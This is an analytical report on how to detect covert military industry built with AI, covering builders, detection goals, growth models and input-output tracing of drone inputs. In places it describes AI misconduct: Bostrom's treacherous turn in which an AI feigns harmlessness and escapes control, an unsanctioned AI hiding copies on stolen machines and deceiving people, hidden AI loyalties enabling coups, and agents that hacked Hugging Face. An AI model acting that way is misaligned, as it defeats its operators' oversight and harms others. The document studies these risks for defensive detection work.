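# Detecting Military Industry Built in Secret with AI

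## What could be built in secret, and by whom

Covert industrial capability is the capacity to make weapons, or the key inputs to weapons, while hiding its existence, scale or purpose from rivals. Governments have long hidden arms production, but AI may reduce the number of people it takes. A secret weapons plant has always employed engineers, managers, buyers and machine operators, any of whom might reveal it. If AI systems come to design products, run factories and manage suppliers, a small group could build weapons-relevant industry with few employees and spread it over many small sites. There is no publicly confirmed case of AI building a covert arms industry, so any assessment of how to detect one has to draw on older weapons programmes, arms-control theory, economic estimates and recent work on hidden data centres.

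### Existence, scale and purpose

An owner can hide a site altogether. Iran, for instance, built a uranium enrichment plant inside a mountain at Fordow and did not declare it until 2009.

An owner can also declare a factory but hide how much it makes. Suppose a government declares a plant that makes 2,000 drones a month on a single day shift, then installs robots that work through the night. With three shifts, the plant would make 6,000 a month with no more cars in the car park. A rival who measured the building's floor but assumed a single shift would underestimate its output by a factor of three.

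An owner can also run a factory openly and hide only what its output is for. A maker of small electric motors might sell to scooter firms and, through a middleman, to a workshop that assembles attack drones. Krejsa and Benich (2026), in *War*, an article on electrical technology and military power, explain why this has become easy. The batteries, motors and small computers in a drone closely resemble those in an electric car or a phone, which is how Chinese firms such as the phone maker Xiaomi and the battery maker BYD could expand into related products. Hiding the output's purpose therefore takes little effort, whereas hiding a site's existence gets harder as more lorries visit it.

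### Four possible builders

Whoever builds in secret is hiding from somebody in particular, and the search depends on what that somebody can get at.

A government that secretly uses AI to arm itself has to hide the work from rival governments, which usually cannot visit the site. They rely on national technical means, which are the satellites, sensors and interception that a state uses without the other side's cooperation. They may also have spies, trade records and whatever inspections a treaty allows. The government doing the building can order its own police and customs service to ignore the work.

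A company building in secret must hide mainly from the state where it operates, which can demand its accounts, read its electricity and customs records, and search its premises with a warrant. But inspectors still need to know where to look and understand what they find. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), a report on how small groups might use AI to seize power, warns that overseers could find hidden loyalties in AI systems very hard to detect if the developer is far ahead of them technically. Inspectors might have similar difficulty understanding a factory that an AI system laid out. A foreign government has none of these legal powers over the company and must search from outside.

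A faction within a state might be a head of government, a group of officers or an agency acting in secret from the rest of the state. Its rivals are the legislature, the courts and the rest of the armed forces. They have formal powers to audit budgets and summon witnesses, but the faction may control the secrecy rules that decide who sees what. Automation would especially help a faction. Davidson and colleagues point out that even dictators depend on soldiers, officials and workers, which spreads power around; AI workers loyal to one person would end that dependence, and a weapons programme staffed by them would have no employees to blow the whistle. A faction's arsenal could also be far smaller than one meant to defeat a foreign army, because coups have succeeded with a few battalions that kept other forces from intervening.

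The rivals of an AI system acting without permission are the company or agency that operates it and governments generally. While the system runs on its operator's machines, the operator can read its logs and cut its power, which is better access than anyone has to a foreign state. If copies run on stolen or rented computers elsewhere, the operator loses this access, and finding them becomes a police investigation across several countries. But unlike a state, an AI system has no territory from which it can lawfully exclude inspectors. It also has no hands, so to make anything it must hire people, deceive them or take over machines that somebody else installed.

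These builders can overlap. A government that bought AI systems secretly loyal to a few insiders could unknowingly host a faction's programme in its own factories.

### Bostrom's covert preparation phase

The worry about an AI system that prepares in secret owes much to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). *Superintelligence 8*, a post from an online reading group on the book, summarises his takeover scenario in four phases. First, researchers build an AI that helps to improve itself. In the second phase, the AI does most of the work of improving itself. In the third, covert preparation, it forms a long-term plan, pretends to be harmless and, if necessary, escapes human control. It acts on the plan openly only in the last phase, overt implementation. In a passage reprinted as *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, Bostrom explains that an AI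 may conceal its plan while it could still lose a confrontation, and wait until nobody can resist. He calls the switch from cooperation to attack the treacherous turn.

The AI in Bostrom's scenarios hides its abilities and intentions more than it hides buildings. Big construction projects come in the overt phase, and he thought one pliable human accomplice would probably be enough until then. That makes sense if the AI designs molecular machinery that builds more machinery, as he imagined. Without such machinery, the AI would need ordinary factories, with deliveries and power lines, for months or years during the covert phase.

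The reading-group post also quotes an objection from the computer scientist Ernest Davis, who thinks Bostrom wrongly assumes that a large gain in intelligence must bring an equally large gain in power. Bostrom compares a supercomputer's relation to people with a person's relation to a mouse, and Davis asks whether an elephant's relation to a mouse might be a better comparison. The objection is somewhat persuasive for industry, where even a brilliant design can't be built until machine tools and materials are available.

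In July 2026, AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI coordinated in ways their operators did not intend and broke into systems at the AI company Hugging Face, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). Running a hidden industry would require far more. The attack lasted six days, the agents were trying to get past a hacking test, and they acted entirely in software. They did not have to buy materials, keep suppliers quiet or repair broken machines.

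### Three stages of AI-driven industry

How long a covert programme must stay hidden and how much of it there is to see both depend on how far machines have replaced people in production. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, divides that change into three stages. Davidson and Hadshar call it a rough research note and express limited confidence in its methods. The stages are more useful for describing how far automation has gone than for predicting its course.

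The scale begins with AI directing human workers. People wear sensors, perhaps just a phone with a camera and microphone, and an AI system watches the work and advises each of them in real time. It also uses the data to improve how whole factories run, and it coordinates scattered workers on complicated projects. Davidson and Hadshar guess that physical output would rise about tenfold, with a factor of two from better workers, three from better organisation and two from people moving into manual jobs. The main attraction for a covert builder is secrecy. If the AI holds the plan, each worker can see a small part of the job, and few people, or none, need to understand the whole. But each worker is still a possible witness to part of the project.

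The next stage is autonomous robot factories. Robots and other machines gradually take over physical tasks until they can do all of them, including making more robots. The industrial base can then grow without human labour, and Davidson and Hadshar tentatively estimate that it would at first double in roughly a year. A single robot probably could not copy itself. They expect that this would take an array of factories, each making parts for machines that make parts for other machines. A builder who wants a self-expanding industry must therefore either conceal the entire array or buy the missing pieces from outside sellers, who keep records that could aid detection.

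The last stage is nanotechnology, meaning very small-scale manufacturing. Small things are quicker to build. Bacteria, for example, reproduce faster than large animals, partly because they have more surface area per unit of mass through which to absorb material. Machines at that scale might eventually make a very wide range of products, and a workshop that used them could be small enough to evade most of the methods states now use to find factories. But nobody has built a general-purpose manufacturing system of this sort, and the case for it rests on biological analogy and basic engineering principles.

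Davidson and Hadshar also expect machine thinking to advance faster than machine labour. Records of office and research work are plentiful, while data on physical tasks is expensive to gather. A company can run millions of copies of a trained AI model at once, whereas even a perfect humanoid robot would take years to produce in the millions. If they are right, the first covert programmes to make serious use of AI would have as many planners as they wanted but would still be short of physical labour.

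### How automated factories are in 2026

Ordinary industrial robots are common, but people still far outnumber them. The International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026) counts a record 5 million in use in 2025, up 9% in a year, with more than 600,000 new installations. China alone installed 354,000, according to DCNews' *Peste cinci milioane de roboți industriali lucrează deja*, a Romanian report of the same figures. The International Federation of Robotics (2026) puts the world average at 152 robots per 10,000 employees. South Korea has the highest ratio, at 1,066 per 10,000, or about one robot for every nine employees.

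Most of these machines are fixed arms that repeat a precise movement at high speed on a line laid out around them. Humanoid robots interest manufacturers because they might work in halls designed for people and switch between jobs, which is the kind of labour a hidden factory would want to replace. *Humanoid robots are starting real jobs* (Sellers, 2026) reports that humanoid shipments quadrupled in 2026, but that most of the machines are still in laboratories and showrooms. Hindustan Times' *Humanoid robots are coming* cites an estimate by the research firm Counterpoint that over 60% of robot shipments in the first half of the year went to entertainment, data collection or research. According to DCNews, carmakers that test humanoids usually have fewer than ten.

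The best-documented trial took place at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina. Centrum.cz's *Humanoidi v autofabrikách zatím prohrávají s lidmi* reports that a Figure 02 robot spent eleven months there and loaded 90,000 sheet-metal parts in about 1,250 hours, or one every 50 seconds. That was its only task, while the people around it moved from task to task and dealt with whatever went wrong. Clubic's *Les robots humanoïdes dans les usines automobiles* reports that BMW's head of logistics at the site told reporters humanoids were still slower than people but improving quickly.

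ZhaoFeng, a Chinese bearing maker, has gone a little further. City News Service's *New Labor Clocks In* reports that 15 humanoids at 15 workstations there handle more than ten types of part with a success rate above 98%. They needed about 15,000 practice grasps before they could hold the parts steadily, and they take 35 to 40 seconds to complete a loading cycle that a skilled worker finishes in about 15. Over the 60,000 parts the robots have helped to produce, a 98% success rate could mean as many as 1,200 failures, each of which someone has to clear. The same report predicts that it will be at least eight years before humanoids take on harder car-factory jobs such as assembling wiring harnesses.

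Some people in the industry expect much faster progress. Alex Gajewski, co-founder of the Californian robotics laboratory Pantograph, told the Hindustan Times that a robot able to assemble others like itself is less than two years away. General-purpose AI models can already steer a robot arm from video, and the average price of humanoids from the Chinese maker Unitree fell 72% between 2023 and 2025. His forecast might come true, but he has a commercial interest in promoting it. Final assembly is also only one part of the array that Davidson and Hadshar describe, and the robots would still need a supply of bearings, motor windings and chips. The International Federation of Robotics, which compiles statistics on robots, expects no mass adoption of humanoids as universal factory helpers in the near or medium term.

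Drone production shows how much military capacity can grow without full automation. Krejsa and Benich attribute the overwhelming majority of casualties in Ukraine to cheap battery-powered drones based largely on consumer technology, and they report that American defence leaders have requested $54 billion for a crash production programme. A covert builder with a few hundred workers and a good supply of ordinary parts could make such drones now, and AI would mainly reduce its need for designers and purchasing staff. Automated laboratories, like automated factories, still need people. Machines can run a series of experiments chosen by software, but technicians stock, calibrate and repair them.

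Manufacturing in 2026 still needs people to build plants and install machines, change lines over to new products, assemble wiring and other flexible parts, repair equipment, and step in when a component arrives bent or in the wrong place. On Davidson and Hadshar's scale, industry is near the start of the AI-directed stage, with some full automation where the work never varies. An AI-run programme that started today could do without many of its managers but would still need fitters and electricians.

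### The basic vocabulary of detection

People who look for hidden industry look for signatures, the observable traces an activity leaves, such as heat, power use, traffic, purchases or chemical residue. Automation would shrink the signatures left by a workforce, such as buses, canteens and wage payments. National technical means such as satellites can detect some signatures from a great distance, including a warm roof or a new road, but others appear only in invoices.

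Few signatures are unique to weapons production. When factories install more than 600,000 robots in a year, a purchase of fifty is very weak evidence of it. Two numbers help an analyst judge such a clue: the base rate, which is how common the thing sought is among all the cases examined, and the false-alarm rate, which is the share of innocent cases that a method flags.

If ten of 100,000 factories secretly make weapons, a screening method that catches all ten and has a 1% false-alarm rate will also flag about 1,000 innocent factories. Roughly one in a hundred flagged factories will be one that secretly makes weapons.

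## How much must be found, and how early

Searchers need specific goals, because they can't measure their work against an order to find a secret arms industry "in time." The goals should state how large an industry they must be able to detect, how quickly, and how often they may miss one. Nuclear inspectors already work to goals of this kind.

### Nuclear safeguards goals

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states do not divert nuclear material from peaceful uses to weapons. Its basic unit is the significant quantity, which the IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) defines as the approximate amount of material that might be enough to make a nuclear explosive. The current values are 8 kg of plutonium, 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, and 75 kg of uranium-235 in uranium enriched to less than 20%, which would need further enrichment for use in a weapon. These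 amounts allow for material lost in manufacturing.

How early inspectors must notice a diversion of nuclear material depends on the conversion time, which is how long a state would need to turn the material into metal parts for a bomb. The IAEA estimates 7–10 days for plutonium or highly enriched uranium that is already metal, one to three weeks for compounds such as plutonium oxide, one to three months for plutonium still inside used reactor fuel, and three to twelve months for low-enriched uranium. It assumes the state has already built and tested everything else, including the factories and the non-nuclear parts of the bomb.

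The goal at each site has a quantity component and a timeliness component. For quantity, inspectors must be able to conclude that nobody removed a significant quantity over a whole accounting period, even a little at a time. For timeliness, they check periodically during the year whether anyone has taken a significant quantity all at once.

No inspection catches everything, so the IAEA also sets a required detection probability in its plan for each state. The figure can vary by state and by route to a bomb. The glossary's example of a single check is a count of fresh fuel with measurements that have a 50% chance of revealing a gross defect. A state that had to get past five independent checks of this kind would succeed only about 3% of the time.

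### A significant quantity of drones, missiles or robots

Physics sets the nuclear values, so 8 kg of plutonium matters in any country, but the number of drones that matters depends on who faces them. A rival needs to prevent a power shift, meaning a change in relative military strength large enough to alter what one side can impose on the other. The equivalent of a significant quantity is therefore the capacity, K, at which power would shift.

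Suppose a country's defences can cope with 100,000 attack drones a month. A neighbour that can build 128,000 a month could overwhelm them for as long as the war lasts. If one unit of capacity is a plant that makes 2,000 drones a month, the neighbour needs 64 plants, so K is 64.

A smaller industry could match that rate of attack for a time by stockpiling. Sixteen such plants would make 384,000 drones in a year, enough for three months of attacks. A goal for drones therefore needs a limit on stocks as well as capacity, though stockpiled drones lose value as their batteries age and defenders learn to jam them.

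For missiles, the number of targets may be a better guide. If a rival keeps its aircraft at 20 bases and an attacker needs ten missiles for each, the significant quantity is 200 missiles, which one modest factory might supply. Robots are harder to count because a robot that welds car doors is not a weapon. They resemble low-enriched uranium, which the IAEA tolerates in larger amounts than highly enriched uranium because it needs further enrichment before it can be used in a bomb. A sensible measure for robots is the number of weapons they could make before anyone could stop them.

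K also varies with the builder. A faction planning a coup may need only enough weapons for a few battalions. At the other extreme, Forethought's podcast *When will AI transform the physical world?*, a conversation between Tom Davidson and the philosopher Will MacAskill, includes the claim that an economy twice the size of a rival's could bring 30 years of technological advantage, enough for military dominance. Nobody could hide an industry that big, so the claim helps little in setting K. Any realistic K is a military judgement about a particular pair of rivals, and it could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

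### The rule for a growing industry

An industry that can build more of itself grows by doubling. Let D be its doubling time in months. If its capacity is C when searchers find it, its capacity t months later is C × 2^(t/D). It reaches a larger capacity K after D × log₂(K/C) months.

The response lag, L, is the time from the first detection to a response that has taken effect. It covers checking the evidence, deciding what to do and doing it. Subtracting it leaves the usable warning time:

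usable warning time = D × log₂(K/C) − L

Searchers are in time only if the answer is zero or more. Rearranged, the condition is that they detect the industry while

C ≤ K × 2^(−L/D)

If K is 64 units and the response lag is 12 months, an industry that doubles every 12 months will double once before the response takes effect, so searchers must find it by the time it has 32 units. An industry that doubles every three months will double four times, so they must find it by the time it has 4 units. The table gives the largest capacity, in units, at which detection is still in time for K = 64.

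| Doubling time | 6-month lag | 12-month lag | 24-month lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 months | 54 | 45 | 32 |
| 12 months | 45 | 32 | 16 |
| 6 months | 32 | 16 | 4 |
| 3 months | 16 | 4 | 0.25 |

The bottom right cell of the table would require searchers to find a quarter of one plant. No plausible search could do that, so the better remedy is to shorten the lag. If K is 32 rather than 64, every limit in the table halves, which shortens the warning by one doubling time. That is a year for a slow industry but only three months for a fast one, so an error in K matters less than a slow response when growth is fast.

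The rule assumes that searchers notice the industry the moment it reaches the limit, but in practice they search at intervals and may miss it. Suppose they search every three months, with a 50% chance of success each time, and want to be at least 90% sure of finding the industry. They need four searches, which together have a 94% chance of success. If the industry doubles every three months and the last search must take place when it has 4 units, the first must take place nine months earlier, when it has half a unit. This calculation also assumes that the searches fail independently, but if one satellite survey misses a plant under a mountain, the next three probably will too.

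### How fast automated industry could grow

Nobody has measured D for a self-expanding industry, because none exists. The available estimates come from economic accounts.

*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) estimates how fast an economy could grow if AI and robots did all the work. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do the work people do at a competitive cost.) The estimate uses input-output tables, in which the US government records what each of 402 industries buys from the others. The paper finds that a fully automated economy using American production methods of 2017 would double its output roughly every year, or in well under two years after allowing for construction time. The same tables could help searchers work out what a hidden industry must buy.

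An economy with a single product, machines, is enough to show the method. Suppose that for every dollar's worth of machines it makes in a year, it uses up 50 cents' worth as inputs, spends 10 cents on replacing worn-out equipment, and needs 60 cents' worth of equipment in place. That leaves 40 cents to invest. Since each extra dollar of yearly output requires 60 cents of equipment, the economy can grow at a rate of 40/60, or about 0.67 a year, and double in just over a year. With hundreds of industries the same balance becomes

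x = Ax + Wx + gBx

where x lists the output of each industry, A the inputs used up, W the replacements for worn-out equipment and B the equipment and buildings that each industry needs. The largest growth rate g that solves the equation is the fastest at which the whole economy can expand in step. It is called the von Neumann growth rate, after the mathematician John von Neumann.

*The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* (2026), Binder's first technical post on the subject, assumes that robots cost $30,000 each and that new equipment takes an average of one month to come into use and new structures six. In its model, the economy then doubles in 1.2 years if factories run at the rate American firms say they could sustain in an emergency, and in nine months if they never stop. Both figures assume that the economy reinvests everything. With a moderate allowance for consumption, the doubling times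 rise to 2.2 and 1.2 years. Comparable tables for other rich countries give similar results.

Davidson and Hadshar's note for Forethought reaches its figure of roughly a year by two simpler methods. They start with American manufacturing, where equipment is worth about twice the value added each year, so factories that made only more factories would need two years to double. Davidson and Hadshar expect skilful AI management to shorten this by a factor of two to four, and settle on a year or less.

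Their other method asks how soon a humanoid robot would pay for itself. A manual worker in the United States earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked day and night, and twice as well as the average person, would do $240,000 worth of work a year, so a $100,000 robot would earn back its cost in five months. But a fast-growing industry soon fills the existing factories and has to build new ones, which raises the estimate to one to two years. Cheap AI planning might lower it to about one year. Davidson and Hadshar give this method less weight, and in their appendix they conclude that real doubling times would probably start at "a few years", which is noticeably longer than the estimate in their main text.

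The agreement of these estimates on roughly a year is modest evidence for that figure, because they are less independent than they look. Davidson and Hadshar credit Binder, among others, with suggesting the comparison of output and equipment, and all the calculations start from American production data and assume that machines can replace every worker.

### Objections to the estimates

Robots have so far multiplied much more slowly. According to Forethought, the most recent doubling of the world's robot stock took six years, and at the 9% growth recorded for 2025, the next would take about eight. Davidson and Hadshar reply that solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have doubled about every two years when demand was strong. Binder adds that the hardware has long been good enough but lacked a competent controller. Industrial arms have been stronger and more precise than human ones for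 half a century, and people have handled radioactive material with remote manipulators since the late 1940s.

Binder's reply is convincing about what robots could do with good enough AI, but it doesn't show when they will have it. The humanoid robots working in factories in 2026 are still much slower than skilled people. A reader who reposted *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), Moorhouse's podcast interview with Binder, commented that Binder shows an industrial explosion is possible but says very little about how likely it is. That seems right, so searchers can use his figures to prepare for a fully automated industry but not to predict whether or when one will appear.

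Some tasks may resist automation. Binder answers that if people still had to do one task in twenty, production could grow twentyfold before it ran short of workers, because everyone freed from the other nineteen tasks could move to that one. This works for a whole economy, but a secret industry can't openly recruit the workers automation frees, and each person it does recruit is a possible witness. If it had 50 fitters and electricians at 4 units, it would need 800 at 64 units.

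The change to fast growth would also take time. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2* (Binder, 2026) starts from today's American economy, which makes too many consumer goods and too little machinery to grow at full speed. Under plausible assumptions about saving and construction, energy production, the paper's proxy for the size of the economy, takes roughly four to five years to double, and the next doubling takes about half as long. But if construction delays are ignored, output of machinery and basic metals doubles within months, because the economy makes so little of them compared with what rapid growth requires. Machinery matters more than total energy output for making weapons, so searchers who set D from the growth of the whole economy could badly overestimate their warning time.

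Computer chips may be a bottleneck too. A commenter on *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* doubted that any amount of money could quickly expand an industry so complex and with such long lead times. Binder replied that chips are a small part of the equipment that growth requires, but conceded that he had not studied the problem in detail and that his broad categories might hide a shortage. The objection still stands, at least for the most advanced chips.

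Another weakness of the one-year estimate is that it implicitly assumes all output is reinvested, as Davidson acknowledged in a discussion under Forethought's note. Economies today reinvest about 20%, and at that rate the doublings would take five times as long. Binder expects competing countries to reinvest much more, and a military programme certainly could. A hidden industry has no consumers to satisfy, so the objection applies less to it than to an open economy.

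Most economists expect much less growth. Binder cites a Nobel laureate's estimate that AI will add about 1% to American output over ten years. He objects that such forecasts assume AI's abilities will stay near their present level, and that anyone who predicts slow growth is implicitly predicting that full automation won't happen. He grants that it may not. The disagreement is therefore mostly about technology, and evidence from factories will do more to settle it than further economic modelling.

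### What secrecy does to the growth rate

The estimates describe an economy that makes everything it needs. Its mines supply its smelters, the smelters supply machine shops, and the shops equip new mines and power stations. To grow at the same rate, a secret industry would have to copy most of this chain, and mines and smelters are hard to hide. If it left parts out, it would have to buy what they make.

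*The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2* has a simple model that is useful here, although Binder built it for an open economy. An automated sector reinvests all its output and also receives a fixed amount of equipment from outside each year. The sector catches up with the outside economy in about five years if that economy contributes 13% of its output, and in about twelve if it contributes only 0.1%. Cutting the contribution by a factor of 130 therefore adds only about seven years, because the sector soon grows mainly by reinvesting its own output.

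In an economy the size of the American one, 0.1% is roughly $30 billion a year, which is a lot of machinery to buy discreetly, although a diversion that small might still escape notice. In this model, a sector that starts from nothing gets more than half of its new equipment from outside until one doubling time has passed. Early detection therefore depends mainly on noticing what the sector buys. Later, when it makes most of its own equipment, it is larger and its buildings and power use are easier to see.

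In the model, the automated sector can also make every kind of equipment it needs, however small the sector is. A real secret industry would probably always have to buy its advanced chips and precision bearings. If each new plant needs $10 million of bought parts, an industry that doubles every year must also double its purchases every year. Going from 4 plants to 8 would cost $40 million in parts, and going from 32 to 64 would cost $320 million. The builder can keep purchases flat to avoid attention, but then the industry stops doubling and adds only the same small number of plants each year.

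Energy imposes a similar choice. A commenter on Forethought's note pointed out that a solar panel takes one to four years to produce the energy used to make it. An industry powered entirely by panels it made itself could not double faster than that. Another commenter replied that better technology might remove the limit, which is true, but the limit still applies to anyone building with today's panels. The builder could instead buy panels or connect to the grid, but either would leave records.

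According to the turnpike theorem, which is part of Binder's model, the fastest way to make any final product over a long enough period is to build up the fastest-growing industries first and switch to that product only near the end. An arms builder following this route would spend years making machine tools, metal and robots, and almost no weapons. Searchers who looked only for explosives or missile parts would find little until the switch, when the capacity would already exist.

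### A steady build from open industry

A builder who keeps purchases flat adds the same number of units each month. If it adds r units a month, the time from detection to K is (K − C)/r, and searchers must find the industry while

C ≤ K − r × L

If K is 64, the response takes 12 months and two new plants open each month, the limit is 40 plants. The whole build takes 32 months, so searchers have 20 months to find it. At four plants a month, the limit falls to 16. At six a month, it falls below zero because the build takes less than 11 months, which is shorter than the response. Searchers would then have to find the programme before its first plant opened, from its orders for machinery or from someone who knew the plan.

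A steady build doesn't need self-copying robots, so a rich state could attempt one now. It relies on existing suppliers, and its speed depends on money and on how much the builder can buy without arousing suspicion. For the rest of the 2020s, this is more realistic than an industry that doubles every three months, because so much factory work still needs people.

Early measurements may not show whether a programme is growing steadily or doubling. Suppose analysts estimate that it had 2 units in January and 4 in April. If it adds the same number each quarter, it will take another 90 months to reach a limit of 64. If it doubles each quarter, it will take 12. By July the steady programme would have 6 units and the doubling one 8, which analysts could not tell apart if their estimate could be wrong by 25% either way. A government that needs 12 months to respond can't wait for a clearer answer,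 because a doubling programme would pass the limit before the response took effect.

### Converted civilian plants

Sometimes the capacity is openly visible. A country with a large electric-scooter industry already has the motor lines, battery plants and assembly halls to make drones in large numbers. If its government prepares the designs, tools and software in advance, it might switch those plants to weapons within weeks. C is then close to K before anyone has done anything wrong, and the growth rule gives no useful limit.

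The IAEA's conversion times are a better model. They too assume that the state has finished all other work beforehand, and the time for highly enriched uranium metal is only 7–10 days. If converting a set of scooter plants takes six weeks and the response lag is 12 months, detection on the first day of the conversion is more than ten months too late.

Six weeks is a guess for converting a well-prepared plant, and many products would take longer. Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2* finds that reusing existing buildings and machines would speed up the growth of the whole economy by a few months at most, because most existing capital is in homes, shops and other things that people still need, or that are useless for building factories. This result doesn't rule out rapid conversion of a few dozen plants whose civilian products already resemble weapons. Robots might shorten the conversion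 if they could change tasks by loading new software. Plants that still rely on fixed machines and trained workers would take longer.

A smaller version of the problem arises when a plant can run for longer hours. In the previous section's example, robots on a night shift tripled a drone factory's output without any new building. If every hidden plant can do the same, searchers must divide K by three before applying the rule. With K at 64 and a 12-month lag, the limit falls from 32 units to about 11 if the industry doubles yearly, and from 4 to a little over 1 if it doubles every three months.

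Where conversion is possible, searchers have to look for the preparations. Scooter factories don't make explosives or warheads, so a government planning a quick switch must stockpile them or build separate plants to make them, and it will probably want to test at least one line. These steps could take months, so searchers have a chance to find them before the six weeks begin. A rival can also count convertible plants as partial capacity, much as the IAEA counts low-enriched uranium, and can prepare a response that takes effect in weeks.

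## What a hidden industry needs and where those needs show

A search can begin with the weapon instead of the factory. An analyst picks a weapon that a rival might want, such as an attack drone, chooses a quantity large enough to matter, and lists what a factory would need to make that many. Most items on the list will be ordinary goods, but a few may be rare enough to reveal the factory.

The IAEA has a list of this kind for nuclear weapons, called the Physical Model. *Updating the Physical Model for Open Source Analysis* (Feldman and Reed, 2017) explains that it has a separate volume for each major step in producing and processing nuclear material, and that analysts use it to connect indicators with nuclear activities. The indicators range from special equipment to traces in the environment, and each is graded strong, medium or weak. A strong indicator is always present when the activity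 occurs and has no other cause. A medium indicator is also always present, but may have an innocent explanation. A weak indicator is sometimes present, so finding it doesn't prove the activity is happening and not finding it doesn't rule the activity out.

A list of indicators for small drones would have few strong ones, perhaps none. Batteries are a medium indicator because every electric drone needs one, but nearly all batteries go into other things.

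### Working back from a drone

Suppose a builder wants 100,000 small attack drones a year, roughly the output of four plants that each make 2,000 a month. Each drone has four motors, a battery, a flight computer, a radio, a camera and a warhead containing 1 kg of explosive. For each input, the analyst asks how many firms sell it and who else buys it. Purchases are easier to trace if few firms sell the input, but they look suspicious only if it also has few innocent buyers.

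The motors contain rare-earth magnets, most of which come from China. Krejsa and Benich describe a similar concentration of supply in batteries and electronics. But makers of cars, toys and power tools buy the same things in far larger quantities, and an order for 400,000 small motors could come from a fan manufacturer. Krejsa and Benich note that the American F-35 fighter also contains Chinese-made parts, so a Chinese motor found in a suspect workshop is weak evidence of who is behind it.

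Explosives have fewer innocent buyers. The 100,000 warheads would need 100 tonnes a year. Mines and quarries use millions of tonnes, but mostly as cheap mixtures based on ammonium nitrate. A small warhead works better with a military explosive such as RDX, which few plants make, so an order for 100 tonnes of it from a scooter firm would be suspicious. A government could take RDX from its own ammunition plants or old shells without buying anything, so explosives are much more useful for detecting production by a company or a faction than by a state.

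Rocket propellant, which electric drones don't need, also has a small market. Most large solid-fuel missiles burn ammonium perchlorate. Few plants make it, and space-launch companies use it too.

Drones can be made with ordinary machine tools. Their frames can be made with moulding machines, 3D printers and cutting machines that any engineering shop might own. Missile engines and uranium centrifuges need more precise machines. Fewer firms make these, and many governments require a licence to export them.

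Drone assembly uses no more power than other light industry and needs little transport. If each boxed drone fills 20 litres, a year's output fits in about 25 large lorries, or one every two weeks. Large-scale computing is much easier to notice. An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, draws up to 700 watts, so 10,000 of them can draw 7 megawatts before cooling, about as much as 6,000 American homes. But a drone workshop may not need many chips of its own, because it could rent computing by the hour, as ordinary companies do.

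Test ranges matter more for missiles than for small drones. A long-range missile usually has to fly hundreds of kilometres before its owner can trust it, whereas a small drone can be tested in a field or an empty warehouse. Staff with rare skills, such as warhead designers, are a useful clue, but AI may reduce the number a builder needs.

### Leontief's equation

A parts list covers only what goes directly into the drone. The firm that makes the motors needs steel, and the steelworks needs motors too. The economist Wassily Leontief developed input-output analysis in the 1930s to study such links between industries. According to Binder, Leontief used it in 1945 to project American steel needs for 1950 and came within a couple of percentage points. American war planners funded his tables to learn how quickly industry could switch to making arms.

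As in the previous section's growth equation, x lists the output of each industry and A the inputs that each dollar of output uses up. Let d list the finished goods that somebody wants. Each industry's output either goes to other industries as an input or leaves as a finished good, so

x = Ax + d

and solving for x gives

x = (I − A)⁻¹d

where I is the identity matrix, the matrix equivalent of the number 1.

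An economy with three industries is enough to show how this works. The table gives the inputs for one dollar of each product.

| Input | Drones | Components | Materials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Components | $0.50 | $0.10 | $0.05 |
| Materials | $0.10 | $0.40 | $0.20 |

Suppose hidden plants make $100 million of drones a year. They directly use $50 million of components and $10 million of materials. Producing those takes another $5.5 million of components and $22 million of materials, and producing those in turn takes $1.65 million and $6.6 million. The rounds keep shrinking, and Leontief's equation adds them all up at once. If c stands for components and m for materials, in millions of dollars,

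c = 50 + 0.10c + 0.05m

m = 10 + 0.40c + 0.20m

Building the drones takes about $57.9 million of components and $41.4 million of materials. An analyst who counted only what goes directly into the drones would miss three-quarters of the materials.

The builder can partly control how much of this an outsider can connect to it. If it buys its components, it orders $50 million of components and $10 million of materials. If it makes the components itself, it buys about $32 million of materials and no components. These purchases are smaller and more ordinary, but it must also hide a component factory.

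These figures cover only the running of existing plants. A programme that is still growing also needs machines, which it must order before it makes its first drone. The analyst can include these machines by adding them to d.

### What shows up in the market

If the whole market for components is worth $10 billion a year, the hidden programme's $57.9 million is about 0.6% of it. If sales normally rise or fall by 3%, or $300 million, from one year to the next, nobody will notice the extra spending. Even a forecast as good as Leontief's steel projection, with an error of 2%, would be out by $200 million, more than three times the programme's spending.

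The programme might stand out once its component demand reached twice the normal variation, or $600 million. By then it would be making just over $1 billion worth of drones a year, which at $1,000 each is more than a million drones, or the output of about 43 plants. In the previous section's example, the industry doubled every year and searchers had to find it by the time it had 32 plants. Searchers who relied on total component sales would therefore find the programme too late.

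A bottleneck, meaning a necessary input that only a small market supplies, can reveal much more. Suppose the drones need thermal cameras to attack at night, and makers sell 500,000 suitable cameras a year, give or take 15,000. A programme making 100,000 drones would raise demand by 20%, nearly seven times the normal variation. Two plants alone would raise it by more than three times the variation. The cameras also limit output, since a builder that has obtained only 10,000 cannot make more than 10,000 drones of this design, however many motors it buys.

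Builders can often get around a bottleneck. The builder in this example could buy 20,000 cameras a year for five years, learn to make its own, or use ordinary phone cameras and attack by day. AI systems that are good at design would make it easier to redesign a product around common parts. They might also change how factories work. Binder acknowledges that the production methods in the 2017 American tables were designed around human workers and would suit a robot economy poorly, so the entries in A may be least accurate for highly automated plants.

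Input-output analysis is also much better at working out a product's inputs than at identifying a product from its inputs, because thousands of products use common parts such as motors and batteries. The proportions sometimes help. A typical small drone has four motors for each battery, while a scooter usually has one, so a firm that claims to make scooters but buys four motors for every battery is probably making something else, which could be drones or toys.

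### Distinguishability and integration

Some technologies are hard to police whichever input an analyst chooses. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) argue that, other things being equal, whether states manage to limit a weapon by treaty depends on two properties of the technology.

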